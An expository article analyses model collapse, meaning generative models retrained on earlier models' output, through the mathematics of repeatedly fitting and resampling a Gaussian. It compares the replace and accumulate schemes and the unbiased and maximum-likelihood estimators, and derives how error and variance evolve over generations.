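# Repeated fitting and resampling as a random walk: what the Gaussian analysis of model collapse predicts for large AI models

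## Retraining on generated data, and the simplest model of it

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that are trained on the output of earlier models. Generative models, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, learn the statistical pattern of a body of text, images or other data and then produce new examples of the same kind. Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of text. People wrote most of it, but a growing part comes from older language models. Errors and gaps in that part can pass into the new model, whose output may in turn enter the training data of a later one. Researchers have studied this loop in experiments and in mathematics. The simplest mathematical version replaces the language model with a bell curve, and the claim that collapse is inevitable rests largely on examples of that kind.

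### How generated data reaches training sets

Some generated text enters training sets by accident, because developers gather much of their text from crawls of the public web. One widely used source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a new snapshot of the web about once a month, according to Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many pages in any snapshot are old, and the share was more than a third among those that appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in crawls from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but that error is far too small to explain the rise. The share in 2026 ranged from around one in ten pages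 on .com domains to about one in a hundred on .edu and .gov domains, so a training set's exposure depends heavily on which pages its builders keep.

Other counts are higher because they exclude older web pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that AI had written or helped write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported a count of articles by the firm Graphite, in which AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and have stayed about level with them since. Dolezal and colleagues studied only text, and they say similar counts for images and other media are urgently needed. They also found that the AI-written and AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the remaining sites were, so a model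 that trains on them starts from a narrower sample.

Developers also add generated data, usually called synthetic data, on purpose. Larger models need larger training sets, and Xu, He and Cheng (2025) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the supply of good human text has not kept pace. Xie and Hu (2026) describe the same practice for images and video in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training recipe for language models. Developers know the source of data they generate deliberately, whereas generated text on crawled pages is seldom labelled as such.

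### The loop

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the usual starting point for the theory. It describes a loop in which someone fits a model to a set of real examples, draws new examples from the model, fits a second model to those, and so on. One round of fitting and drawing is a generation. The letter n counts generations, and M is the number of examples that each generation draws.

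Their general version lets each new dataset mix output of the newest model, data of the kind the previous generation used, and data from the original source, in proportions α, β and γ that sum to 1. For the theorems they set β and γ to zero, which leaves only the newest model's output. The article as first printed mistakenly set α and γ to zero, which would have excluded the models' output from training entirely. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the line, but uncorrected copies still circulate.

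Later authors call the scheme in those theorems *replace*, because each generation trains only on the newest generated data. Under the alternative, *accumulate*, each generation trains on all earlier data plus the newest. If every generation contributes 1,000 examples, the tenth model under replace trains on 1,000 examples, all from the ninth model. Under accumulate it trains on 10,000, including the 1,000 real examples, which stay in the training set even as their share falls with each generation.

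*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares the two schemes and finds that the choice greatly affects the long-run error. Accumulate is closer to how the web behaves. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) quotes the investor Appenzeller, who says that mass deletion is "not what is happening on the internet". The diagram in the *Nature* article shows accumulate, with each model's output joining the existing data, but the article's theorems assume replace. Other schemes fall between the two, such as one where the dataset grows but each model trains on a fixed-size sample from it.

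### Three sources of error

The name "model collapse" appeared a year before the *Nature* article. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) first called the effect "model dementia", but changed the name after readers objected. They adapted the new name from "mode collapse", a fault in which an image generator produces only a few different pictures.

They divide collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, the rare cases far from the typical ones. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution very different from the original, often with much less variety.

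The *Nature* article traces both stages to three kinds of error that compound over the generations. *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand of the real examples has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies will then never produce it. *Functional expressivity error* comes from a model too limited to represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will put probability in the valley between them however much data there is. *Functional approximation error* comes from imperfect training, such as a bias in the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or a badly chosen objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. The 2023 preprint listed only two kinds because it grouped the functional errors together.

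Shumailov and colleagues rank finite sampling as the primary cause. The preprint's reason is that, without sampling error, using a model that is too simple causes damage only once. The first fit removes the two humps, and the next bell curve reproduces the first one exactly. This argument covers limited expressiveness but not a training bias that recurs in every generation. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* contains a counterexample, a model of regularised density estimation in which variety shrinks every round even with infinitely many samples. The ranking is therefore best read as applying to the simple cases where sampling error acts alone.

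### A bell curve in place of a language model

The simplest of those cases, also in the supplement, uses a single Gaussian, the familiar bell-shaped curve. Its mean μ and variance σ² determine it completely. The mean is the centre of the curve, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ, which gives the typical distance. About 68% of draws land within one σ of the mean and about 95% within two. The few draws farther out on either side are in the tails.

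To fit a Gaussian to M numbers x_1, …, x_M, the supplement uses the standard formulas:

μ_1 = (1/M) Σ x_j

σ_1² = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (x_j − μ_1)²

It then draws M new numbers from a Gaussian with mean μ_1 and variance σ_1², fits again to get μ_2 and σ_2², and repeats. The scheme is replace. A Gaussian can represent Gaussian data perfectly and the formulas need no training procedure, so both functional errors are absent, and whatever goes wrong is the work of finite samples. (The preprint introduces the same example as one where functional error compounds sampling error, but with Gaussian data there is no functional error to compound.)

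Dividing by M − 1 in the second formula makes it an unbiased estimator, meaning that it is right on average. Dividing by M instead gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed numbers most probable. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because numbers always cluster more tightly around their own mean than around the true mean. At M = 100 the shortfall is 1%, which hardly matters for a single fit, but repeated fitting lowers the expected variance by another 1% each generation. Such a systematic change is called drift. With the unbiased formula, the expected variance stays the same from one generation to the next.

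Even unbiased estimates have sampling error. With 100 draws, the fitted mean is typically off by a tenth of σ and the fitted variance by about 14%; with 10,000 draws, the errors are a hundredth of σ and about 1.4%. Unlike in ordinary statistics, the next sample is centred on the fitted mean μ_1 and carries no new information about the true mean μ, so each generation's error adds to those of the generations before it.

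This is a random walk, a quantity that changes by a random step each round with no force pulling it back. In the textbook case, a walker repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to take one pace left or right. The average position of many walkers stays at the start, since left and right are equally likely. But the walkers spread out, and their expected squared distance from the start equals the number of steps. After 100 tosses a walker is typically about 10 paces away, and after 10,000 about 100. In the Gaussian loop, the fitted mean is the walker, and its typical step length is the current fitted standard deviation divided by √M, so larger samples give shorter steps. Xu and colleagues extend this to parametric models in general, where the sample size sets the length of the step and the estimation method sets its direction.

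In the supplement, the expected error accordingly grows linearly with n. This result describes an average over many runs. Two variances matter here, and they can behave very differently. The fitted variance σ_n² is the variance of the model that a particular run has reached. The across-run variance is the spread of generation-n samples over all possible runs, including the scatter of the fitted means from run to run.

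### What counts as collapse

Whether the Gaussian loop "collapses" depends on the definition of collapse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use, some of which conflict. Four are directly relevant to the Gaussian case.

| What authors call collapse | The quantity that degrades | The Gaussian loop under replace, M fixed |
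|---|---|---|
| Growing expected error | Distance between fitted and true distribution, averaged over runs | Grows without limit |
| Vanishing variance | σ_n² in a single run | Shrinks to zero with probability 1 |
| Lost tails | Probability the model gives to rare values | Goes to zero once σ_n² does |
| Worse than with real data | Error compared with a model fitted to real data | Worse on average from generation 2, though a lucky run can do better |

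The toy model meets all four definitions of collapse, which makes it easy to switch between them without noticing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the 2023 preprint does this. It defines collapse by lost tails and blurred-together modes, then proves that an expected distance diverges. That distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, whose square, for two one-dimensional Gaussians, is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the divergence comes entirely from the means, not from the shrinking variance. (They give the limit of the variance part as zero. In one dimension it tends to σ² in a single run, because the fitted standard deviation shrinks to zero while the true one is σ, but it stays bounded and their point stands.) The preprint's experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model, fits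 yet another definition, the appearance of text that the original model would never have produced.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figure. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on a growing pile of real and generated pictures. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* treats the same plot as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because it uses the word to mean error that grows forever. Both readings fit the measurements, and which one is more useful depends on whether the concern is picture quality or runaway error.

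Defining collapse as growing error leaves open how to measure the error. Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, ran the loop with kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. In some runs, the error measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence rose and then levelled off, while the Wasserstein distance kept rising. The variance in Borji's Gaussian run grew, as expected, because the method blurs the data slightly in every round. That run shows growing error without vanishing variance, so the two definitions are not equivalent once the fitting method changes.

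Shumailov and colleagues argue that model collapse affects all generative models that train on their predecessors' output. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the most alarming predictions rest on assumptions that don't match how developers build training sets, above all the assumption that new data replaces old data, though they still expect real losses in the tails. The Gaussian loop has a single distribution with two parameters, an unbiased fitting rule and no outside data, whereas large models have many parameters, biases of their own and a steady supply of human data. Which parts of the Gaussian result still apply to them?

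## Why the expected error grows in a straight line

Each assumption of the Gaussian loop is used at a particular line of the derivation, so readers can see there what would change if that assumption failed. The mean is derived first, then the variance, and adding the two gives the expected error.

### One generation

Let μ_0 = μ and σ_0 = σ describe the true curve. Let M_i be the number of draws from the generation-i model, so that M_0 counts the real examples. The average of M_i draws from a Gaussian is itself a Gaussian quantity. It is centred on μ_i, and its standard deviation is σ_i/√M_i. The next fitted mean is therefore

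μ_{i+1} = μ_i + σ_i Z_{i+1} / √M_i

where Z_{i+1} is a standard normal draw, a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It is independent of everything that happened in earlier generations. This is the step of the random walk, and its length varies because σ_i is itself the outcome of earlier sampling.

For the variance, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the step as a multiplication:

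σ_{i+1}² = σ_i² × χ² / (M_i − 1)

Here χ² (chi-squared) is the sum of the squares of M_i − 1 independent standard normal draws. The count is M_i − 1 because the fit measures distances from the sample's own mean. Each squared draw averages 1, so the sum averages M_i − 1 and the whole factor averages exactly 1. With the unbiased estimator, then, the expected fitted variance stays at σ² in every generation:

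E[σ_n²] = σ²

(E stands for the average over all possible runs; in a single run the variance shrinks towards zero.)

### Adding up the generations

μ_{i+1} varies from run to run because the previous mean already varies and the new sample adds its own error. The law of total variance combines these two sources by splitting the variance of any quantity into the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. For example, the variance of children's heights across a country is the average variance within schools plus the variance of the schools' average heights.

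In the loop, a group consists of all runs that share the same history up to generation i. Within such a group, μ_{i+1} has variance σ_i²/M_i, and its average is μ_i. So

Var(μ_{i+1}) = E[σ_i²]/M_i + Var(μ_i) = σ²/M_i + Var(μ_i)

The true mean does not vary, so the recursion starts from zero and gives

Var(μ_n) = σ² (1/M_0 + 1/M_1 + … + 1/M_{n−1})

Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, proves the same formula for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. The sum in brackets, Σ 1/M_i, can stay finite if the sample sizes grow fast enough. With M fixed, it equals n/M, and the variance of the fitted mean rises in a straight line, by σ²/M every generation.

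A second use of the same law gives the across-run variance. A draw from the generation-n model varies because the model has a width, which contributes E[σ_n²] = σ², and because the model's centre differs from run to run, which contributes Var(μ_n). The total is

across-run variance = σ² (1 + Σ 1/M_i), or σ² (1 + n/M) for constant M

Shumailov and colleagues state this formula only to first order in 1/M. They write a generation-n draw as a sum of random terms containing square roots of the fitted variances. Because the mean and variance of these roots involve unwieldy gamma functions, they drop the small terms and call the result quite accurate from about M = 100. But the formula is exact for every M of at least 2. Each root multiplies an independent standard normal draw, so the variance of the product depends only on the average of the root's square, which is exactly σ². The cross terms vanish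 because the normal draws have mean zero.

The straight-line growth also doesn't depend much on the bell shape, because the argument uses only the fact that each model has the mean and variance fitted to its sample. Fitting a uniform distribution by its mean and unbiased variance would give the same straight line.

### Two worked cases

With M = 1,000 and n = 100, n/M is 0.1, the across-run variance is 1.1σ², and the typical (root-mean-square) error in the fitted mean is √0.1 σ, or about 0.32σ. If the data were adult heights with σ = 7 cm, the hundredth model's average would typically be off by 2.2 cm, compared with 0.22 cm (0.032σ) for a single fit to 1,000 real heights. The error is ten times larger after a hundred generations, rather than a hundred times, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

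With M = 1,000,000 samples per generation and n = 10 generations, the across-run variance is 1.00001σ² and the typical error in the mean is about 0.003σ, or a fifth of a millimetre in the example of heights. That is a tenth of the typical error in one fit to 1,000 real examples. At this sample size, the error would reach 0.32σ after 100,000 generations. The error depends on the ratio n/M, so it can't be predicted from the number of generations alone.

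In the first case, the expected variance of the hundredth model is still σ². The extra 0.1σ² in the total of 1.1σ² comes from variation between runs in where the centre lies, so it doesn't mean that repeated training makes output more varied. A developer who has trained only one chain of models has one centre and one width, and cannot observe this variation.

Once n is much larger than M, the root-mean-square error is a misleading guide to the error of a typical run. Shumailov and colleagues plot single runs of about a thousand generations. For M = 100 the formula gives a root-mean-square error of √10 σ, about 3.2σ, but every run in the plot stays within one σ of the true mean. A run takes very small steps once its fitted variance has shrunk, so the average squared error comes mostly from rare runs whose variance has grown and whose steps are very large.

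### The distance from the true curve

The across-run variance does not measure how far a fitted model is from the original. For that, Shumailov and colleagues use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, and they give its expected value as about

(3/2) σ² Σ 1/M_i

The factor 3/2 combines two quite different contributions. One is the expected squared error of the mean, which is σ² Σ 1/M_i exactly, by the derivation above. The other is the expected squared error of the standard deviation:

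E[(σ_n − σ)²] = E[σ_n²] + σ² − 2σ E[σ_n] = 2σ² − 2σ E[σ_n]

The expected variance stays fixed, but the expected standard deviation does not. The average of square roots is lower than the square root of the average: the numbers 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, while their roots average only 0.97. For large M, each generation multiplies the expected standard deviation by roughly 1 − 1/(4M). With constant M the second contribution is therefore about

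2σ² (1 − e^(−n/(4M)))

While n is small compared with M, this is close to σ² n/(2M). Adding the mean's contribution, σ² n/M, gives the factor 3/2. At larger n the two contributions stop growing in proportion, as the values for M = 1,000 show (all in units of σ²).

| Generation n | Error of the mean | Error of the standard deviation | Expected squared distance | First-order formula, (3/2) n/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
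| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.84 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2.00 | 102 | 150 |

So the line is only approximately straight. Its slope starts at 1.5σ²/M and falls to σ²/M once the standard deviation's contribution has levelled off at 2σ² and only the mean's contribution still grows.

Half of the 2σ² ceiling comes from runs whose standard deviation has shrunk to zero. Nearly all runs end up like this, each with a squared error of σ². The other half comes from the very few runs whose variance has become enormous, which keep the average variance at σ².

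The distance also varies a great deal between runs. To leading order the mean's part has variance 2σ⁴n²/M² and the standard deviation's part adds σ⁴n²/(2M²). The standard deviation of the squared distance is then about 1.6σ² n/M, slightly larger than its expected value of 1.5σ² n/M. Knowing the average says little about any particular run. (Shumailov and colleagues also give a formula for this variance, but it is too low. After one fit it comes to 1.5σ⁴/M², although the mean's part alone contributes 2σ⁴/M².)

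Another measure of error would not give a straight line at all. Xu and colleagues analyse a version of the loop in which the mean is known and only the variance needs fitting. They measure the squared error of the fitted variance itself, rather than of its square root, and its expected value is

E[(σ_n² − σ²)²] = σ⁴ [(1 + 2/M)^n − 1]

The expected squared error grows exponentially. For M = 100 and n = 500, it is about 20,000σ⁴. Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with σ = 1 and found an average squared error above 12,000. Most of that came from the run with the largest fitted variance, which exceeded 10,000. Its squared error, divided by the 10,000 runs, adds about 10,000 to the average.

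In the same loop, the expected error can thus grow in a straight line for the mean, level off for the standard deviation and explode for the variance. The straight line holds for the fitted mean, but it isn't a general law about how fast models get worse.

### The same loop with maximum likelihood

Everything so far rests on dividing by M − 1 when fitting the variance. Maximum likelihood divides by M. The step for the mean is unchanged, but the factor that multiplies the variance now averages (M − 1)/M, or 1 − 1/M. After n generations of constant size M,

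E[σ_n²] = σ² (1 − 1/M)^n

The steps of the mean shrink along with it. Generation i contributes E[σ_i²]/M to the variance of the fitted mean, so the contributions form a geometric series:

Var(μ_n) = (σ²/M) [1 + (1 − 1/M) + … + (1 − 1/M)^(n−1)] = σ² [1 − (1 − 1/M)^n]

Adding the two gives σ², so the across-run variance stays constant across generations for any M. Dividing by M instead of M − 1 removes the divergence, even though it changes the variance estimate from a single fit to 1,000 numbers by only a tenth of a percent.

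An identity explains why. A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood matches both the average of its sample and the average of the sample's squares:

μ_{n+1}² + σ_{n+1}² = (1/M) Σ x_j²

The average square of a sample equals, in expectation, the average square of the model that produced it. If each fit divides by M to calculate the variance, sampling and refitting therefore leave the expected total unchanged. They move spread from the width of the individual models into the scatter of their centres, as the widths shrink towards zero. Dividing by M − 1 instead makes each fit right on average, but it multiplies every fitted variance by M/(M − 1), which adds σ²/M of new variance each generation. The growth is unlimited because this correction is repeated at every fit, adding σ² n/M over n generations, which is exactly the growth in the across-run variance.

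Suresh and colleagues find a similar balance in a model with two humps of equal width, placed symmetrically around zero. Under maximum likelihood, each hump's squared distance from zero plus its variance stays constant on average.

The Wasserstein-2 distance changes too. With maximum likelihood, each generation multiplies the expected standard deviation by about 1 − 3/(4M), and the two parts of the expected squared distance add up to roughly

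2σ² (1 − e^(−3n/(4M)))

For small n/M this is again (3/2)σ² n/M, so the expected error initially grows along the same line for both estimators. The two errors differ noticeably only when n is comparable to M.

| With constant M | Unbiased (divide by M − 1) | Maximum likelihood (divide by M) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fitted variance | σ² | σ² (1 − 1/M)^n |
| Variance of the fitted mean | σ² n/M | σ² [1 − (1 − 1/M)^n] |
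| Across-run variance | σ² (1 + n/M) | σ² |
| Expected squared distance while n is far below M | about (3/2)σ² n/M | about (3/2)σ² n/M |
| Expected squared distance in the long run | Grows without limit | Levels off at 2σ² |

In the first worked case, with M = 1,000 and n = 100, maximum likelihood gives an expected fitted variance of 0.905σ² and a variance of the mean of 0.095σ². The typical error in the mean is 0.31σ, compared with 0.32σ under the straight-line formula, a difference too small to matter in practice. After 10,000 generations, the typical error is 1σ, compared with 3.2σ under the formula.

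Maximum likelihood is not the safer choice, even though its error stays bounded. In the long run its fitted variance shrinks to zero, which is complete collapse by the vanishing-variance definition, and its fitted mean settles at a random point. Across runs, that point has mean μ and variance σ², the same as a single draw from the original curve. The expected squared distance is therefore 2σ², with σ² from the misplaced centre and σ² from the missing width.

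### What large models use

The choice of estimator matters because the standard training objective for large models is maximum likelihood, rather than something like the unbiased formula. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, call maximum likelihood perhaps the most fundamental way to fit a generative model and note that it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss. Developers minimise this loss when they train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A neural network has no simple counterpart to the choice between M and M − 1, and its training procedure adds biases of its own. Still, of the two Gaussian loops, the maximum-likelihood version, whose error is bounded, is the more reasonable stand-in for a language model.

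The simplest possible language model, a list of word frequencies, supports this. Suresh and colleagues study a loop that draws M words from such a list, counts them, and uses the counts as the next list. The observed share of a word is the maximum-likelihood estimate of its frequency, and here it is also unbiased. Suppose a word starts with frequency p and has frequency p_n after n generations. One round of sampling adds a variance of p_n(1 − p_n)/M, and on average it reduces p_n(1 − p_n) by the factor 1 − 1/M. The same sum as before gives

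Var(p_n) = p(1 − p) [1 − (1 − 1/M)^n]

For a word with frequency p, the variance of the error initially follows the maximum-likelihood formula for the Gaussian mean, with p(1 − p) in place of σ². If the word makes up 1% of the text and each generation has a million words, the typical error after ten generations is 0.03 percentage points. The variance grows almost linearly at first, but it is bounded because a frequency must stay between 0 and 1. If the loop runs long enough, this word disappears in 99% of runs and is the only word left in the other 1%.

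## Why a single run still loses its variety

Theorem 3.1, the main Gaussian result in the *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues, combines two limits that seem to conflict. With a fixed sample size and the unbiased formulas, the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows to infinity, yet the fitted variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The original data need not be Gaussian, because the first fit keeps only their mean and variance.

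The expected distance from the original data grows to infinity, but this is an average over all possible runs. In any single run, the distance settles at a finite value while the variance shrinks to zero. The infinite limit is still commonly misread as describing a single run. For example, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, describe the learned distribution under replace as "progressively diverging" from the original data, which is true only of the expected distance.

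### Gains and losses that do not cancel

Each generation multiplies the fitted variance by a random factor, χ²/(M − 1), which averages exactly 1. With M = 100, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%. If one generation raises the variance by 14% and another lowers it by 14%, in either order, the variance ends at 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of its starting value. The two changes average to zero, but the run has lost 2% of its variance in two generations, or about 1/M per generation.

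Logarithms make this exact, because they turn the product of factors into a sum:

ln σ_n² = ln σ² + Σ ln(χ²_i / (M − 1))

The sum has one independent term for each of the n generations. The logarithm of the fitted variance is therefore a random walk whose steps have the same distribution however small the variance has become.

To find the average step, write the factor as 1 + x. Here x averages zero and has variance 2/(M − 1). For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so

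average step ≈ −1/(M − 1)

variance of the step ≈ 2/(M − 1)

Ott proves that the average step is strictly below −1/(M − 1) for every sample size, so the approximation slightly understates the loss. The unbiased estimator removes the drift from the variance, but the logarithm of the variance still drifts downward.

For M = 100, the average step is −0.01 and the typical random part is 0.14, so the drift is hard to see for many generations. After n generations, the drift adds up to −n/(M − 1), while the random parts, which partly cancel, add up to about √(2n/(M − 1)). The two are equal in size after about 2M generations. By then, roughly 84% of runs have a smaller variance than they started with, and the drift increasingly dominates after that. By the law of large numbers, the average step over a long run approaches its expected value, which is negative. The logarithm of the variance therefore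 goes to minus infinity, and the variance to zero, with probability 1.

Nothing in the loop pulls the variance back up. A model that has lost half its variance produces data with half the original variance, and the next fit estimates that smaller value correctly on average. In exact arithmetic, the variance keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. On a computer, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, numbers have limited precision, so a run eventually produces the same number over and over.

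### How long the variance lasts

A sum of many independent steps is close to Gaussian, so its median is close to its mean. The median fitted variance, the value that half of all runs fall below, is then

median of σ_n² ≈ σ² e^(−n/(M − 1))

It halves about every 0.69M generations.

| Samples per generation, M | Median variance halves after | Median variance falls to 1% after | Median variance after 10 generations | Runs whose variance has grown after 10 generations |
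|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 generations | 456 generations | 0.90σ² | 41% |
| 10,000 | 6,930 generations | 46,000 generations | 0.999σ² | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 693,000 generations | 4.6 million generations | 0.99999σ² | just under 50% |

"With probability 1" applies to a loop that runs forever. Over ten generations with a million samples each, the median run loses a thousandth of a percent of its variance. Random variation is much larger, about 0.45% in either direction, so a developer who compared the tenth model with the original would be almost as likely to find a gain in variance as a loss.

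Larger samples also slow the loss in simulations. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that larger samples markedly delayed the decay under plain replace in Gaussian loops with 100, 300 and 500 samples per generation. For a single bell curve, the formula gives halving times of about 69, 207 and 346 generations for these sample sizes.

Maximum likelihood, the version of the loop closer to how developers train language models, loses variety about twice as fast. Dividing by M instead of M − 1 multiplies every fitted variance by an extra (M − 1)/M, which adds about another −1/M to each step of the log variance. The median variance then falls like e^(−2n/M) and halves every 0.35M generations, which is about 34 generations for M = 100 and 347,000 for M = 1,000,000. Individual runs narrow faster in this loop even though its average behaves better, with an expected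 distance from the original that stays bounded, as the previous section showed.

Rare values disappear well before most of the variance does. In the original distribution, 4.6% of draws fall more than two standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has halved, only 0.5% fall that far out, assuming the mean has not moved. The share beyond three of the original standard deviations drops from 0.27% to about 0.002%. Collapse therefore comes much earlier if it is defined as the loss of the tails than if it is defined as the loss of nearly all the variance.

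### Why the average hides the loss

The expected variance stays at σ², so if nearly every run loses its variance, a few runs must gain a great deal. When the logarithm of a quantity is Gaussian, the quantity's average is e raised to the logarithm's mean plus half the logarithm's variance. In the log walk, the mean change is −n/(M − 1), and half the variance of that change is n/(M − 1). These cancel, so the average variance stays at σ² while the median falls towards zero.

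For their loop with a known mean, Xu and colleagues prove in one theorem that the expected squared error grows exponentially, even though the probability that the fitted variance lies below any given positive threshold goes to 1. Because the mean is known, the fit divides by M, and the estimate is both unbiased and maximum likelihood. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor χ²/M, where χ² is the sum of M squared standard normal draws. The square of this factor averages 1 + 2/M. The factors are independent across generations, so these averages multiply to (1 + 2/M)^n after n generations, which produces the exponential growth.

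They tested this with M = 100 and σ = 1, using 10,000 runs for each of five lengths from 100 to 500 generations. The share of runs with a fitted variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% at generation 100 to over 70% at generation 500. The log walk, whose steps in this loop have a mean of about −1/M and a variance of about 2/M, predicts nearly the same shares, as the following values show.

| Generation | Median fitted variance | Runs with variance below 0.05 | Expected squared error of the variance |
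|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 8% | 6 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 31% | 51 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 50% | 379 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 64% | 2,750 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 74% | 20,000 |

By generation 500, about eight runs in a batch of 10,000 would typically account for half of the batch's total variance. The squared error is even more concentrated, with half of its theoretical value of 20,000 coming from runs rarer than one in a billion, which a simulation of this size will almost never contain.

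The simulated average of over 12,000, which came mostly from one run with a variance above 10,000, is therefore weaker support for the theoretical figure than it seems. Under the log walk, a batch of 10,000 runs has only a 3 or 4% chance of containing such a run at generation 500. More typically, the largest variance would be a little over 1,000 and would add somewhat over 100 to the average squared error instead of 10,000. The simulated figure came near the theoretical one by luck, and most repetitions would give a far lower number. The share of collapsed runs is a much steadier measurement, with a sampling error below half a percentage point for 10,000 runs.

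Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge collapse by single runs, because nobody can afford to train thousands of chains of large language models, and an average over chains describes something no developer will see. They therefore say that a loop collapses if, for some fixed distance, the probability that the fitted parameters are at least that far from the true ones approaches 1 over successive generations, and larger samples do not change this.

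This definition rightly focuses on the outcome of a single chain, because a developer has only one. But it takes the number of generations to infinity before increasing the sample size, so it ignores how long collapse takes. A loop counts as collapsing whether it needs 69 generations or 693,000 to lose half its variance. For a practical forecast, the definition also needs to specify a number of generations.

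### Where the mean comes to rest

The fitted mean moves in smaller steps as the fitted standard deviation shrinks. Suresh and colleagues plot 25 runs that start from a standard Gaussian with 100 samples per generation. In every run, the standard deviation goes to zero and the mean levels off at a different value.

They explain the levelling off by the steps shrinking to zero, but the sum of the step variances, Σ σ_i²/M, must also stay finite in each run. Steps with typical lengths 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on shrink to zero, but their variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum of these grows without limit, so the walk never settles. Ott proves that the sum is finite here by showing that the fitted variance eventually falls at least exponentially fast. The later steps then add almost nothing, and the mean settles with probability 1.

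One can also work out where it settles. Given the sequence of variances in a run, the final mean is a Gaussian quantity centred on the true mean, with variance Σ σ_i²/M. This sum differs from run to run. It is around σ² in an ordinary run and enormous in the few runs where the fitted variance grew first. Mixing Gaussians of such different widths produces a curve with very heavy tails. For large M, it is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled by σ. Its formula is simple:

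probability that the mean settles within xσ of the truth = x / √(2 + x²)

Half of the runs therefore settle within 0.82σ of the true mean, about 58% within 1σ, 90% within 3σ and 99% within 10σ. The remaining runs can settle so far away that the variance of this distribution is infinite, even though every final distance is finite. This is how the diverging expectation of Theorem 3.1 appears at the end of the runs.

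The sample size M does not appear in the formula, so a larger constant sample size delays the final state but doesn't bring it closer to the true distribution. In that state, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is σ², from the lost width, plus the squared offset of the mean. The distance is therefore at least σ, and in half of all runs it is below about 1.3σ.

Ott proves that the mean, the variance and the Wasserstein-2 distance all converge in this way, and concludes that the loop collapses if collapse means vanishing variance, but not if it means diverging error. The conclusion about error depends on measuring it separately for each run. The more usual definition averages the error over runs first, and Ott's calculation of the expected distance confirms that this average diverges.

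### A guaranteed rate

The log walk gives a good approximation to the time of collapse, but it relies on the sum of the steps being nearly Gaussian. Suresh and colleagues prove a bound that needs no such approximation. If σ is the standard deviation at which the loop starts and M is at least 3, the chance that the fitted standard deviation is still above some level ε after n generations satisfies

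P(σ_n > ε) ≤ (σ/ε) e^(−n/(4M − 1))

Each generation multiplies the expected standard deviation by roughly 1 − 1/(4M), so after n generations it is at most σ e^(−n/(4M − 1)). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the standard deviation exceeds ε is at most this expected value divided by ε. The same argument would fail for the variance, because its average never falls. The bound also holds when each fit divides by M, because that only makes the fitted standard deviations smaller.

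Earlier work by Bertrand and colleagues had shown exponential decay, but researchers could evaluate their bound only by simulation. The explicit version can be turned around to give a waiting time. The chance that a run still has a standard deviation above ε is below δ once

n > (4M − 1) ln(σ/(εδ))

With M = 100, this bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs have lost nine-tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,110 generations. The actual time, estimated from the log walk, is about 1,290 generations, so the bound is somewhat conservative.

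The median variance, which describes a typical run, falls like e^(−n/(M − 1)). The bound falls more slowly, like e^(−n/(4M)), because it also has to cover runs whose variance has stayed high by chance. In the log walk, the share of runs that still have at least their original variance shrinks at roughly this slower rate, so there is little room to improve the bound's exponent.

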